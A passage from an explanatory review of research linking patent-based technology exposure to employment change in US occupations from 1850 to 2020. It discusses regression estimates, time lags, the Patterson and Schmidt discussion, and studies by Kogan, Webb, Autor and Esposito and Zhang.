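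These links are clear on average but of little use for forecasting growth in a single occupation. The equations in the paper's main table explain between 2 and 7 percent of the variation in growth within each period. The 7 percent comes from a twenty-year equation that also includes the occupation's size and its growth in the previous decade, so exposure accounts for only part of it. If scores follow a bell curve, an occupation two standard deviations above the average is more exposed than about 98 percent of occupations. The estimate without concentration puts its growth about 16 points below average. Growth has a standard deviation of about 75 percent, so if it also follows a bell curve, such an occupation would still outgrow the average one about 42 times in 100.

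### Differences between periods

Liu and colleagues also split the data into three overlapping periods. The estimates in this table come from equations that include both measures.

| Period | Mean exposure, ten years | Mean exposure, twenty years | Concentration, ten years | Concentration, twenty years | Variation explained, twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1920 | −8.8 (3.5) | 2.6 (6.2) | 3.3 (3.2) | −8.6 (5.6) | 2% |
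| 1910–1970 | −15.4 (3.7) | −33.2 (6.3) | 12.4 (4.1) | 23.1 (7.1) | 5% |
| 1960–2020 | −15.0 (2.7) | −29.3 (5.0) | 4.3 (2.3) | 9.6 (3.8) | 9% |

The two estimates in the first row cover different decades, which may explain why there is a loss over ten years but no clear effect over twenty. Because of a gap in the 1890 records, no ten-year comparison can start or end in that year. The ten-year estimate covers only 1850 to 1880 and 1900 to 1910, while the twenty-year estimate also includes 1880 to 1900 and 1910 to 1920. The link is weakest in those added years. When the twenty-year equation is estimated separately for each starting decade, the effects are close to zero between 1880 and 1920.

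They suggest several reasons. The technologies of those years may have helped workers, especially skilled office workers, more than they replaced them. In the model, the mean effect is near zero when ν is close to χ, although concentration would still matter unless ψ were also close to ν. Railroads opened distant markets to manufacturers, which may have raised demand for factory workers even as machines took over some of their tasks. Immigration between 1870 and 1914 supplied many people suited to factory work, and the division of labor allowed less skilled people to make goods that once required an artisan.

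The last reason is that the census often gave factory workers and artisans different codes, which could hide a real effect. If machines moved shoemaking from workshops to factories, patents for shoe machinery would match both the artisan shoemaker and the factory operative. Artisan jobs would shrink as factory jobs grew, and the two changes would partly cancel out in the estimate. The data can't show how much of the weak result comes from coding and how much from the technology of the time.

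The rest of the analysis uses only data from 1910 onward, so the link is well supported for about 110 years, although the record begins in 1850. The link is especially strong between 1910 and 1940 in equations that also include industry patenting. The paper relates this to research by the economic historian Alexander Field, who called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the 20th century. The exposure scores leave out the pace of invention, so the same score should go with a larger effect in a decade with more invention.

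The concentration estimates are less stable. They are large in the middle period, but after 1960 the ten-year estimate is less than two standard errors from zero. As the comparison of language models showed, the mean-exposure estimate for the middle period also depends heavily on whether concentration is in the equation. The two measures move closely together, so only the occupations where they differ help separate their effects.

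### Manual and cognitive tasks

Patents have also shifted toward cognitive tasks. According to NBER, manual tasks fell from about 88 percent of the matches between patents and tasks in 1850 to about 60 percent in 2010, while cognitive tasks rose from 8 to 36 percent. Interpersonal tasks, such as selling or teaching, never accounted for more than about 5 percent.

To see whether the effect depends on the kind of task, Liu and colleagues split each occupation's mean exposure into three parts, one for each kind. Each part is the average exposure of the occupation's tasks of that kind, multiplied by those tasks' share of all its tasks. The table gives the ten-year estimates without concentration. The paper does not state a common scale for these estimates and the ones above, so their signs and precision are more informative than their sizes.

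| Period | Manual | Cognitive | Interpersonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910–1970 | −1.8 (0.4) | 5.3 (1.5) | −1.1 (2.8) |
| 1960–2020 | −2.6 (0.3) | −1.3 (0.6) | 0.7 (4.2) |

Exposure of manual tasks is associated with slower employment growth in both periods, over both ten and twenty years, whether or not the equation includes concentration. Exposure of cognitive tasks is associated with faster growth in the earlier period and slower growth in the later one. The paper's explanation is that adding machines and similar inventions made office workers more useful, while software from the 1960s onward could do some of their work.

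The evidence that the sign changed is stronger than the evidence for the later losses. The two cognitive estimates differ by 6.6, about four times the standard error of the difference if they are independent. The later estimate is only about two standard errors below zero, and over twenty years it is about 1.6 standard errors below (−2.1, with a standard error of 1.3).

The cognitive gains are also harder to interpret because these measures multiply exposure by the share of tasks of each kind. An occupation made up mostly of cognitive tasks will tend to score high on cognitive exposure even if its tasks match an ordinary number of patents. Office and professional work grew quickly in the early and middle twentieth century as firms became larger and more people finished school, so some of the positive estimate could reflect that growth rather than the patents.

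For interpersonal tasks, the paper finds no systematic link and suggests that social skills "may provide some insurance" against labor-saving technology. The standard errors are too large to support much optimism. In the later period, the range within two standard errors runs from about −8 to 9, which includes effects much worse than the one for manual tasks. Few patents resemble interpersonal tasks, so there is little evidence about what happens when one does.

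The reversal for cognitive tasks is a serious problem for forecasting. A forecaster who fitted this equation to the half century before 1960 would have expected inventions for cognitive work to go with faster employment growth, but over the next sixty years they went with slower growth. The earlier estimate was statistically clear, and a larger sample from the same years would have made the forecaster more confident in the wrong sign.

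### Gains in industries with faster patent growth

A technology can also raise employment across a whole industry by lowering the industry's costs or giving it new products to sell. In the model, new products raise demand for everyone's work. Lower costs do so only if θ is larger than χ, meaning customers switch between industries more readily than firms switch between occupations.

The census has recorded industries consistently since 1910, which allows Liu and colleagues to treat the same occupation in two industries as separate observations. A clerk in a bank and a clerk in a railroad company have the same exposure score, but their industries may patent at different rates. For each industry the authors calculate

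patent growth = ln(patents in this period) − ln(patents in the previous period)

where both periods last ten or twenty years. They use growth because their method persistently assigns large numbers of patents to some industries, such as "miscellaneous manufacturing," and few to others.

In industries where patenting grew one standard deviation faster, employment grew 8 to 11 log points more over ten years and 17 to 20 more over twenty. The lower figures come from equations that remove fixed differences between sixteen broad sectors, and the higher ones from equations that also let those differences change from decade to decade. In the same ten-year equations, employment grew 8 log points less in occupations with one standard deviation more mean exposure. An occupation with one standard deviation more exposure than average would therefore roughly keep pace with average employment growth if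 patenting in its industry also grew one standard deviation faster than average. In the discussion printed with the paper, Lawrence Schmidt said this combination is likely to be common because the most exposed workers tend to be in the industries with the most technological progress.

The industry gains are much smaller in recent decades, although the paper describes them as broadly comparable across periods. Over ten years, they range from 12 to 17 points for 1910 to 1970 and from 4 to 5 points for 1960 to 2020. Patents and employment again cover the same years, so part of the link could come from growing industries paying for more research. The instrument for industry patenting is too weak over ten years to settle this, though it gives similar estimates over twenty years.

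Between 1910 and 2020, employment in low-skill services grew by 1.7 percentage points a year more than in production, transportation and construction. Equations that combine the three measures account for 0.8 points of that difference. Employment of managers, professionals and technicians grew by 2.1 points a year more than in the same manual occupations, and the equations account for 0.9 points of that gap. This pattern is known as polarization, in which employment shifts from the middle of the wage scale to both ends. The fitted values show it as early as 1910 to 1960, although many economists had dated it to the years after 1980.

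These percentages are ratios of fitted to actual differences, not shares of a fixed total, so they can exceed 100. Occupations with many women outgrew those with few by 0.8 points a year between 1980 and 2020, but the fitted difference is 1.2 points, or 145 percent of the actual one. Either other forces worked in the opposite direction or the estimates are too large. In most other comparisons, the fitted values have the right direction but are too small. Pinelopi Goldberg raised this in the discussion and asked whether the lack of task weights was distorting the estimates.

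### Patterson's objections

The missing weights also affect what the concentration estimate means. Patterson (2025), in *Discussion of “Technology and Labor Markets”*, presented weights for the twelve tasks that a language model had listed for a telephone operator in 1920. Five tasks in the core activity of connecting calls together have 80 percent of the weight and directory assistance has 4 percent, but the equation counts all twelve tasks equally.

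Two invented cases show what can go wrong. In one, patents match the five core tasks, each with an exposure of 0.12. In the other, patents match only directory assistance, with an exposure of 0.6.

| Tasks that patents match | Mean exposure, equal weights | Exposure concentration, equal weights | Mean exposure, Patterson's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five core tasks | 0.05 | 0.0035 | 0.096 |
| Directory assistance | 0.05 | 0.0275 | 0.024 |

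With equal weights, mean exposure is the same in both cases, but concentration is about eight times as high in the second. With Patterson's weights, mean exposure is four times as high in the first. If employment falls more when patents match the core tasks, that difference will appear in the regression as an effect of concentration.

Patterson interprets the positive estimate to mean that jobs survived where technology spared their core task. When a machine takes over an occupation's main task, the paper's model allows workers to shift to their remaining tasks, while her interpretation suggests that few of them will keep their jobs. She expects the truth to combine elements of both.

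Schmidt replied that a language model gives important work more weight by splitting it into more tasks. This is partly right for telephone operators. If connecting calls were a single task, the list would have eight tasks and connecting calls would count for 12.5 percent. Splitting it into five tasks raises that to 42 percent, about half of the 80 percent in Patterson's slides. The 80 percent is uncertain because it also comes from a language model.

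Patterson's other objection is to the industry estimates. In the model, part of the industry gain comes from automation itself, which lowers costs and brings in customers. But the data include every patent assigned to the industry, whether or not it relates to automation. While automatic exchanges were replacing telephone operators, other inventors were developing amplifiers for long-distance calls, cables that carried more calls at once, and telephones with less echo. All of these made telephone service more attractive. The estimates show that industries with faster patent growth added more jobs, but not how many of those jobs came from automation. She suggested separating automation patents from the rest.

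The equation also gives every occupation in an industry the same gain. Better long-distance lines probably created work for technicians but did nothing for operators whose local calls now went through a machine. Averaging the gain across both groups makes the effects on them look more alike than they were. In her view, the estimate of technology's contribution to polarization may therefore be too low.

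Papanikolaou accepted that the model can't capture such differences. He said he and his coauthors were exploring a version in which some occupations supply inputs to others, so that a technology could help one group in an industry more than another. He also thought their industry estimates were somewhat too low, because many of the gains occur within individual firms and the census data don't identify employers.

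## How the estimate changes as the gap grows

The census estimates for 1850 to 2020 compare patents with employment change over the same years, so they can't show whether exposed occupations keep losing employment afterward, recover, or lose the most decades later. Answering that requires a longer gap between the patents and the employment change. But the same occupations tend to match many patents decade after decade, so a loss that seems to follow old patents may be due to newer ones.

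### Why employment may respond late

A patented invention changes employment only when employers use it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, treat technical capability, commercial scale and labor market adjustment as distinct stages, and many years can pass between them.

The barcode, patented in 1952, is an example of how a patent could affect employment only decades later. A shop gains little from a scanner until manufacturers print codes on their goods, and manufacturers have little reason to print codes until many shops have scanners. If barcodes eventually reduced the number of cashiers, a same-period estimate for the 1950s would miss the loss, and only a later-window estimate for the third or fourth decade after the patent would capture it.

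However, the delay in the data may be shorter than the actual delay between invention and adoption. The 1952 patent's title, "Classifying Apparatus and Method," doesn't mention shops or cashiers. Inventors keep patenting improvements while a technology spreads, and a later patent for a checkout scanner would describe a cashier's work more directly. Cashiers' exposure might therefore have risen shortly before shops bought the equipment, even though the original idea was decades old.

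Factories once drove their equipment from a central engine through shafts and belts. Esposito and Zhang describe how electric motors gradually replaced these systems while firms redesigned their layouts and production processes. Economists call this redesign complementary investment, because the new technology is worth much less without it. A firm that had recently paid for a steam engine and a building designed around it had good reason to delay switching to electricity.

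Firms may also wait for a recession to install labor-saving machines. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, followed the fifth of occupations with the highest patent exposure in 1985. Their share of US employment fell sharply around the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2007–2008 and declined only slightly in between. The share held by the occupations with the most routine work fell more steadily. One explanation, from research by the economist Miao Ben Zhang, is that firms prefer to install labor-saving machines when they expect low profits for a while. If so, some of the losses linked to exposure in 1985 came more than twenty years later. But many highly exposed occupations are in manufacturing, which tends to shrink in any recession, so the timing alone doesn't show that firms were installing machines.

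### Why the effect may fade

Once every employer that could profit from a machine has bought it, there are no more jobs for it to replace. Employment in the exposed occupation stays lower but stops falling relative to other occupations. In the invented example of the ledger copyists, this happens after three decades.

New kinds of work can also reverse part of a loss. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate by Autor and colleagues that about three in five US workers in 2018 held jobs whose titles had appeared since 1940. Using the same data, they report that titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of labor in 1990. Titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4 percent in 2000, 23 years after the first mass-market personal computers.

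That increase fits the idea that a technology creates much of its new work long after it arrives. But Esposito and Zhang also report a count by the economist Jeffrey Lin, who used a different baseline list of titles for each decade. In Lin's count, the share of employment in new work fell from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000. Because the two counts differ on whether the 1990s produced an unusually large amount of new work, they are weak evidence that much of it came late.

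New job titles affect an occupation's estimate only if they fall under the same census code. Fingernail technicians count as personal appearance workers, so growth in their numbers can offset losses in other jobs in that group. Work that gets its own new code can't offset the old occupation's losses.

The effect can also fade because newer technology targets other occupations. The estimates compare occupations with one another, so if inventors turn from weaving to bookkeeping, bookkeepers begin to lose jobs too and the weavers' relative loss shrinks. Such shifts are slow. Liu and colleagues report a serial correlation from one decade to the next of 0.90 for mean exposure and 0.71 for exposure concentration, so most occupations with high mean exposure in one decade also have it in the next.

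### Fifty years of employment change

To look for delayed effects, Liu and colleagues kept the exposure period at ten years and measured employment change over ten to fifty years. For patents of the 1920s, the employment periods run from 1920 to 1930, 1920 to 1940, and so on up to 1970. Their equation also includes exposure in the previous decade and the occupation's earlier share of employment. They use an instrument, a variable meant to isolate the part of exposure that is unrelated to confounders.

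The cumulative loss associated with mean exposure grows as the period gets longer, then levels off after about five decades. The gain associated with exposure concentration follows a similar path. The 95 percent intervals widen over time. The paper shows the estimates in a chart without printing their values.

Each later-window estimate is the difference between two cumulative estimates, so the shape of the curve shows roughly how large it is. If the loss keeps growing for most of the fifty years, exposed occupations must have continued to fall behind when the patents were already ten, twenty or thirty years old. The later-window estimate is close to zero where the curve flattens, which happens only at the edge of the chart. There is no sixth decade of data, so it is unclear whether the losses had ended or only paused.

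The later-window estimates are also much less certain than the cumulative ones. Suppose the cumulative estimate is −40 after forty years, with a standard error of 9, and −42 after fifty years, with a standard error of 11. Both are far from zero, but the estimate for the fifth decade alone is only −2. If the two cumulative estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is

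√(9² + 11² − 2 × 0.9 × 9 × 11) ≈ 4.9

The range within two standard errors is about −12 to 8, so the fifth decade could have brought a substantial recovery or a loss almost as large as the typical first-decade loss. These numbers are invented, but the same problem affects any later-window estimate that a reader derives from a cumulative curve with wide intervals.

The estimates for gaps of different lengths also come from different decades. The data end in 2020, so the fifty-year estimate can't include patents issued from 1980 onward, when software became the largest source of exposure. The ten-year estimate does include those decades. If software affects employment sooner or later than machinery did, this difference in the sample changes the shape of the curve. The record since 1850 also contains only three fifty-year periods that don't overlap. The regression includes many occupations,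 but the same few wars, depressions and booms affected all of them.

#### Why the ten- and twenty-year columns can't be compared

In the paper's main table, the estimate for mean exposure is −13.2 over ten years and −21.2 over twenty. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of a longer gap, because the twenty-year estimate also uses patents from all twenty years. The additional 8-point loss therefore can't be attributed to patents from the first decade alone.

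The estimate would grow between ten and twenty years even if patents had no delayed effect. Suppose one standard deviation of exposure lowers employment by 13.2 log points in the same decade and has no effect later. An occupation one standard deviation above the average in two successive decades would then lose 26.4 log points. Exposure averaged over two decades varies slightly less between occupations than exposure in one decade, which brings the expected estimate to about −25.7 per standard deviation. The actual estimate is smaller, at −21.2 with a standard error of 3.33, so the increase is not evidence of a delayed effect.

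### What persistent exposure can produce

Persistence causes a similar problem when researchers hold the patent period fixed. If weavers' tasks match many patents from the 1920s, those tasks will probably match many patents from the 1930s too. An estimate for the older patents will then include some of the effect of the newer ones.

A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose patents affect employment only in the decade in which they are issued:

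growth in a decade = −13 × exposure in that decade + other influences

Suppose also that the serial correlation of 0.9 applies again in each further decade, so that exposure has a correlation of 0.81 with exposure two decades earlier and 0.73 with exposure three decades earlier. A regression of employment growth on exposure from k decades earlier will then give, on average,

estimate = −13 × 0.9^k

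Each number in the table comes from a separate regression that includes exposure from only one decade. The last column shows what would happen if patents had their entire effect two decades later.

| Decades between patents and employment change | Estimate if the whole effect is immediate | Estimate if the whole effect comes two decades later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.0 | −10.5 |
| 1 | −11.7 | −11.7 |
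| 2 | −10.5 | −13.0 |
| 3 | −9.5 | −11.7 |
| 4 | −8.5 | −10.5 |
| 5 | −7.7 | −9.5 |

Even when the effect is immediate, the estimate for patents that are five decades old is −7.7, although those patents stopped affecting employment long ago. A researcher who saw only that estimate might conclude that automation takes half a century to have its full effect on the labor market.

Because exposure persists, a real delay can also be hard to detect. If every loss comes two decades after the patents, the same-period estimate is still −10.5, because occupations with high exposure now usually had high exposure twenty years ago. The two cases never differ by more than 2.5 points in the table, and a standard error of about 2 is too large to distinguish them reliably from any single estimate. The same-period estimates from the census could therefore partly reflect older technology that employers were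 only then adopting.

The example also matters for the fifty-year curve. Liu and colleagues conclude from it that their main estimates probably understate how much labor reallocation technology causes. Their conclusion follows if the original patents cause the later losses. But the cumulative estimate in the example grows from −13 to −24.7, −35.2, −44.7 and −53.2 even if each decade's losses come only from that decade's patents.

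The equation includes the previous decade's exposure, which helps separate the effects of 1920s patents from those of 1910s patents. This doesn't solve the problem, because the growth in the example comes from patents of the 1930s and later, which the equation leaves out.

The real curve seems to flatten, but this is uncertain. In the example, the fifth decade still adds 8.5 points to the loss, so a real curve that was flat by then would mean either that exposure persists less over long periods than the example assumes or that the exposed occupations had begun to recover. Exposure could well persist less, since patents shifted from manual toward cognitive tasks over the twentieth century. It could also persist more, if some occupations always match many patents because of the kind of work they involve.

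#### Adding recent exposure

Researchers can try to separate old patents from new ones by including both in the same equation. If the whole effect is immediate, the estimate for recent exposure will be −13 on average, and the estimate for older exposure will fall to zero. But both will be much less precise. When two measures have a correlation of r, including both multiplies each standard error by about

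1 ÷ √(1 − r²)

For patents one decade apart, r is 0.9 and standard errors grow by a factor of 2.3. Only occupations whose exposure changed between the two decades help separate the effects, and few change much when the correlation is this high. The problem is smaller when the gap is longer. At three decades, r is 0.73 and the factor is about 1.5.

A fuller test would relate employment growth in one later decade, such as the 1960s, to exposure in several earlier decades together. Standard errors for the middle decades would be about three times as large as usual, because exposure in each is closely related to exposure in the decades before and after. A standard error of 2 points would become about 6, just small enough to detect a loss of 13 points that came entirely from one decade's patents. If the same loss came equally from three decades' patents, each would account for only about 4 points,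 too little to detect.

This test could also hide a real effect of older patents. Suppose a scanner patent of the 1950s led other inventors to develop better scanners in the 1970s, and shops then needed fewer cashiers. The original invention would be one cause of the job losses, but an equation that included patents from both decades would attribute them to the 1970s patents.

A forecaster has less need to know which patents cause the later losses. If occupations with high exposure in the 1920s are likely to have high exposure in the 1940s, the earlier exposure can help predict slow growth in the 1940s even if the older patents no longer affect employment. The prediction would still be weak, because same-period exposure accounts for about 2 percent of the differences in growth between occupations. In the example with an immediate effect, exposure from three decades earlier would account for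 about 1 percent.

### Patents that come before the employment change

Kogan and colleagues provide better evidence on the first twenty years because they measure exposure at the start of a period and employment growth afterward. Their 2021 paper covers 1850 to 2010 and uses breakthrough patents. A July 2022 revision covers 1910 to 2010 and averages exposure over the ten years before each census.

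Both versions report average annual growth. Multiplying by the number of years gives cumulative estimates, and subtracting the ten-year estimate from the twenty-year one gives a rough estimate for the second decade. The table also includes figures from slides by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues for *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*. These figures use exposure averaged over the previous decade but keep the longer census period. All figures are in log points per standard deviation of exposure.

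| Version | Employment change covered | First ten years | First twenty years | Implied second decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 paper | 1850–2010 | −4.3 | −15.0 | −10.7 |
| Slides | 1850–2010 | −4.8 | −15.4 | −10.6 |
| July 2022 revision | 1910–2010 | −6.4 | −17.4 | −11.0 |

In all three versions, the loss is larger in the second decade than in the first. Controlling for the occupation's growth in the previous decade makes the losses slightly smaller, but the second decade's loss is still larger. With this control, the estimates in the 2021 paper, for example, are −3.3 after ten years and −13.2 after twenty, which implies a loss of 9.9 points in the second decade.

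In the 2021 paper, the second-decade loss of 10.7 points is at least three standard errors from zero. A reader can't calculate the exact standard error of this loss, but because the loss is a difference between two estimates, its standard error is at most the sum of theirs, which is about 0.9 plus 2.4, or 3.3. It is less certain that the loss was larger in the second decade than in the first. The two losses differ by 6.4 points, and the standard error of that difference could be as high as 4.2.

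The estimate appears to grow as the gap lengthens, as one would expect if employers took ten years or more to adopt many of the inventions. Persistence alone would produce a different pattern. In the example with an immediate effect, the estimate shrinks from −11.7 in the first decade after the patents to −10.5 in the second. This growth is the best evidence for delay in these census comparisons.

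But the ten- and twenty-year estimates don't use exactly the same observations. In the July 2022 revision, the ten-year estimate includes growth from 2000 to 2010, while the twenty-year estimate has no period starting in 2000. The 2000 to 2010 period makes up about a seventh of the ten-year observations, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the estimates. Errors from changing occupation codes also accumulate as the gap grows.

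The link also varies across starting years. When Kogan and colleagues estimated the twenty-year relationship separately for each census, it was negative for all starting years except 1860 and 1940. The estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero for seven starting years: 1880, 1910, 1920, 1950, 1970, 1980 and 1990. A forecaster in 1940 relying on the average from earlier decades would have expected losses in exposed occupations over the next twenty years, but the estimate for that period was not negative.

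Longer gaps also improved the fit somewhat. In the 2021 paper, exposure accounted for 1.6 percent of the variation in growth over ten years and 4.3 percent over twenty. An occupation can have an unusually good or bad decade for many reasons, and some of these fluctuations cancel out over a longer period.

#### Yearly data since the 1980s

Kogan and colleagues use annual survey data for 1985 to 2018 to look at shorter gaps. In these data, employment grew about 1.1 percentage points less per year in occupations with one standard deviation more exposure, whether they measure growth over five years or twenty. They take the similar estimates as a sign that the effects are permanent.

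A constant annual rate means that the loss kept growing. At 1.1 log points a year, it reached about 5.5 log points after five years and about 22, or 20 percent, after twenty, with about as much lost in the second decade as in the first. If the whole loss had come in the first five years and then lasted, it would still be about 5.5 log points after twenty years, an average of less than 0.3 points a year.

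Slow, steady adoption could produce this result. So could a series of new patents aimed at the same occupations, each with an immediate effect. Unlike the longer census record, these data show no sign that losses accelerate after the first decade. Either recent technologies spread faster or the pattern in the older data comes partly from differences between the census samples.

The losses also persist over a somewhat longer gap of 32 years. In their July 2022 revision, Kogan and colleagues ranked occupations by exposure in 1980 and compared employment in 1980 and 2012. More exposed occupations grew more slowly within the same industry. Because the comparison measures only the total change, it doesn't show whether the losses continued after 2000 or were complete by then.

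### Older and newer firms in the same industries

A loss can also fade because new firms hire while older firms shrink. Esposito and Zhang looked for this pattern in census data on US employers from 1978 to 1998. They split employment in each of 84 industries between firms that started before 1977 and firms that started in 1977 or later. Firms never changed groups, so one that opened in 1980 still counted as newer in 1998.

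Each industry's score combines its 1980 mix of occupations with the automation patents that Autor and colleagues had matched to those occupations for the 1980s. Employment in each later year was then compared with the industry's total employment in 1978, among industries of similar initial size in the same broad sector. Because changes for both groups are measured against the same total, they add up to the change for the whole industry.

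The table shows the estimates for one standard deviation more exposure, in percentage points of the industry's 1978 employment. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Change since 1978 | Firms operating before 1977 | Firms started in 1977 or later | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1982 | −4.95 (1.84) | 0.82 (1.28) | −4.13 |
| By 1998 | −9.39 (6.57) | 5.94 (7.17) | −3.45 |

By 1982, older firms in more exposed industries had fallen well behind older firms elsewhere in employment, and newer firms had made up almost none of the difference. By 1998, the older firms' shortfall had nearly doubled, but extra jobs at newer firms offset about 63 percent of it. If these figures are right, total employment in exposed industries fell behind early and then kept pace with other industries for sixteen years, so the cumulative estimate for the whole industry would have leveled off after 1982.

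Only the early part of this account has strong support. The shortfall at older firms in 1982 is more than two standard errors from zero, and Esposito and Zhang say that it is precisely estimated through the 1980s. By 1998, the range within two standard errors runs from about −23 to 4 for older firms and from −8 to 20 for newer ones. Both ranges include zero, so the data are consistent with no effect and the later recovery is only suggestive. The 1998 estimate for older firms is about 1.4 times its standard error, although Esposito and Zhang say that the standard errors exceed the estimates for both groups by then. Their statement is correct for newer firms.

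In the economy as a whole, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year between 1982 and 1998, while existing firms lost a net 0.96 million. By 1998, firms that started in 1978 or later held 42 percent of payroll employment. Some of this shift would have happened even without new technology, because the group of older firms can lose members but never gain any. The relevant evidence about automation is therefore the comparison between more and less exposed industries.

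The timing of the patents is a bigger problem for a causal interpretation. The exposure scores use patents from throughout the 1980s, but the best-supported loss occurred between 1978 and 1982, before most of those patents existed. Older technology may have caused this early loss, since industries with high exposure in the 1980s probably had high exposure in the 1970s too. The exposed industries may also have been especially sensitive to the deep US recession in 1982.

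Kogan and colleagues also tracked employment in manufacturing industries year by year after a rise in breakthrough patents, using data from 1958 to 2018. A one-standard-deviation increase in innovation was associated with about 2 percent more output, 3 percent more output per worker and slightly lower employment over six years. Here too, industry totals changed much less than employment in the most exposed occupations. An industry can replace typists with programmers without becoming smaller, and a new firm can restore the industry's headcount without hiring anyone in the occupation that shrank. So the recovery that Esposito and Zhang's estimates suggest can coexist with occupational losses that last for decades.

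## Studies of particular technologies, periods and regions

The long census comparisons average over patents of every kind, which can hide a strong effect of one technology among weaker effects of others. Researchers who study a single technology, period or region get more varied results. Some find that automation reduced employment in exposed occupations, while others find that places with more automation gained jobs, and much of this disagreement comes from differences in what they compare.

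### Robots and software since 1980

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, tested his scores on two technologies that were already widespread, industrial robots and software. Employment and wages declined in the occupations whose tasks overlapped most with each technology's patents. He compared occupations within the same industry from 1980 to 2010. The table shows the difference between occupations at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure.

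| Technology | Share of industry employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 9 to 18 percent lower | 8 to 14 percent lower |
| Software | 7 to 11 percent lower | 2 to 6 percent lower |

The ranges cover estimates from equations with different controls and aren't confidence intervals. If scores follow a bell curve, the 25th and 75th percentiles are about 1.35 standard deviations apart. The robot estimates are then between −7 and −15 log points per standard deviation, and the software estimates are between −5 and −9. These changes are over thirty years, so they are small compared with the losses of about 11 points in a single decade that Liu and colleagues found for 1960 to 2020.

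Webb's comparison has no defined time lag between patents and employment. Because his scores don't change over time, a patent from the end of the period counts as much as one from the beginning. He also chose technologies that he knew had spread, whereas a forecaster in 1980 would have had to guess which of the many patented machines would reach a workplace.

### Automation and augmentation before and after 1980

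Autor and colleagues tested whether automation and augmentation patents are associated with opposite changes in employment. They divided each industry's workers by occupation, giving 6,520 groups for 1940 to 1980 and 27,380 for 1980 to 2018, and compared groups within the same industry, such as bookkeepers and tellers in banking. They measured exposure as the logarithm of the number of matched patents over the same four decades as the employment change.

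The table shows the difference in employment growth per decade, in log points, associated with one more unit of exposure, which means about 2.7 times as many matched patents. Standard errors are in parentheses. The second and fourth rows compare occupations only with others in the same broad group (one of twelve, such as production or clerical work).

| Equation | Automation, 1940–1980 | Automation, 1980–2018 | Augmentation, 1940–1980 | Augmentation, 1980–2018 |
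|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within industries | −1.47 (0.40) | −3.86 (0.34) | 1.85 (0.39) | 1.27 (0.21) |
| Within industries and broad groups | −0.27 (0.64) | −1.98 (0.46) | 2.12 (0.38) | 0.78 (0.23) |
| Within industries, with instrument | −3.97 (1.77) | −5.05 (0.66) | 5.78 (2.21) | 3.35 (0.91) |
| Within industries and broad groups, with instrument | −2.79 (2.95) | −5.07 (0.92) | 5.24 (2.42) | 2.79 (0.93) |

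The effects look small because the unit is small compared with the range of exposure, which runs from a few hundred matched patents in some groups to millions in others. In the first row, an occupation with ten times as many automation patents as another, but the same augmentation exposure, grew about 9 log points more slowly per decade after 1980. Before 1980, the difference was about 3 log points.

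The evidence of losses from automation is much stronger after 1980. In the earlier period, the automation estimate is close to zero when the comparison is limited to occupations in the same broad group. The loss in the first row therefore comes mainly from differences between groups, such as production workers and professionals, whose employment could have diverged for many other reasons. The augmentation estimates are clearly positive in both periods.

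Autor and colleagues also see signs that automation has become more harmful. In the first row, the two automation estimates differ by 2.4, about 4.6 standard errors if they are independent. With the instrument, they differ by only 1.1, well within one standard error. The estimates for the two periods are also based on different task dictionaries, occupation codes and patents, so one unit of exposure may not mean the same thing in both. Autor and colleagues say their measures are too new to settle the question.

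The standard errors for automation are probably too small. Augmentation scores vary by industry and occupation, but an occupation has the same automation score in every industry, so the 27,380 groups after 1980 have only about 306 different automation scores. If typists do badly in banking for some unmeasured reason, they may do badly in insurance for the same reason, but the standard errors are calculated as if the two outcomes were independent.

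The losses extend beyond manufacturing. Over the full period from 1940 to 2018, the automation estimate without the instrument is −2.65 (0.33) outside manufacturing and −1.01 (0.37) within it. Total pay in an occupation changed by about as much as employment. Individual workers' pay may still have fallen, because shrinking occupations tend to keep their more experienced and better-paid workers, which can hide such a fall.

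#### How leaving out augmentation can hide losses

Because automation and augmentation exposure tend to rise together, a study that counts only automation patents will also pick up some of the gains from augmentation. When both kinds of exposure have the same spread, the result is

estimate without augmentation = automation effect + (correlation × augmentation effect)

The table applies this formula to the first-row estimates, using the correlation between the two scores, which was 0.63 in the earlier period and 0.74 in the later one.

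| | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation effect | −1.47 | −3.86 |
| Correlation × augmentation effect | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| Estimate without augmentation | −0.30 | −2.92 |

A study of automation patents alone might therefore find almost no loss of employment before 1980, even though the fuller equation shows one. Similarly, an equation with only augmentation exposure would give about −1.6 (1.27 − 0.74 × 3.86) after 1980, wrongly suggesting that augmentation patents reduce employment. These figures are approximate because the two scores don't have exactly the same spread.

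When Autor and colleagues included only automation exposure in their analysis of new job titles, occupations with 10 percent more automation patents gained about 1.3 percent more new titles in a decade. After they added augmentation exposure, the automation estimate fell from 12.75 (3.93) to 1.89 (4.52), which is indistinguishable from zero, so augmentation accounted for almost all of the apparent link between automation patents and new titles.

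The smaller estimate, which does not control for augmentation, can still be the right one for a forecast based only on an occupation's automation score, because it includes the effect of the augmentation that tends to accompany automation. It is misleading only as a measure of what automation does by itself.

#### Earlier breakthroughs as an instrument

Demand can also distort the comparison. When customers want more of what an occupation produces, employers hire more workers and inventors have more reason to patent tools for the job. This would make automation look less harmful than it is and augmentation look more helpful. Autor and colleagues try to avoid this by using only the part of patenting that follows from earlier breakthroughs.

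One study matches patents issued two decades earlier to occupations and counts only the breakthrough patents. It classes a group of workers as exposed if its number of matched breakthroughs is above the median, which it calculates separately for manufacturing and other industries because manufacturing produces so many patents. It also controls for whether the group was above the median for matches to all patents from those earlier decades. It therefore compares occupations that had similarly high or low exposure to older patents overall but happened to receive different numbers of breakthroughs.

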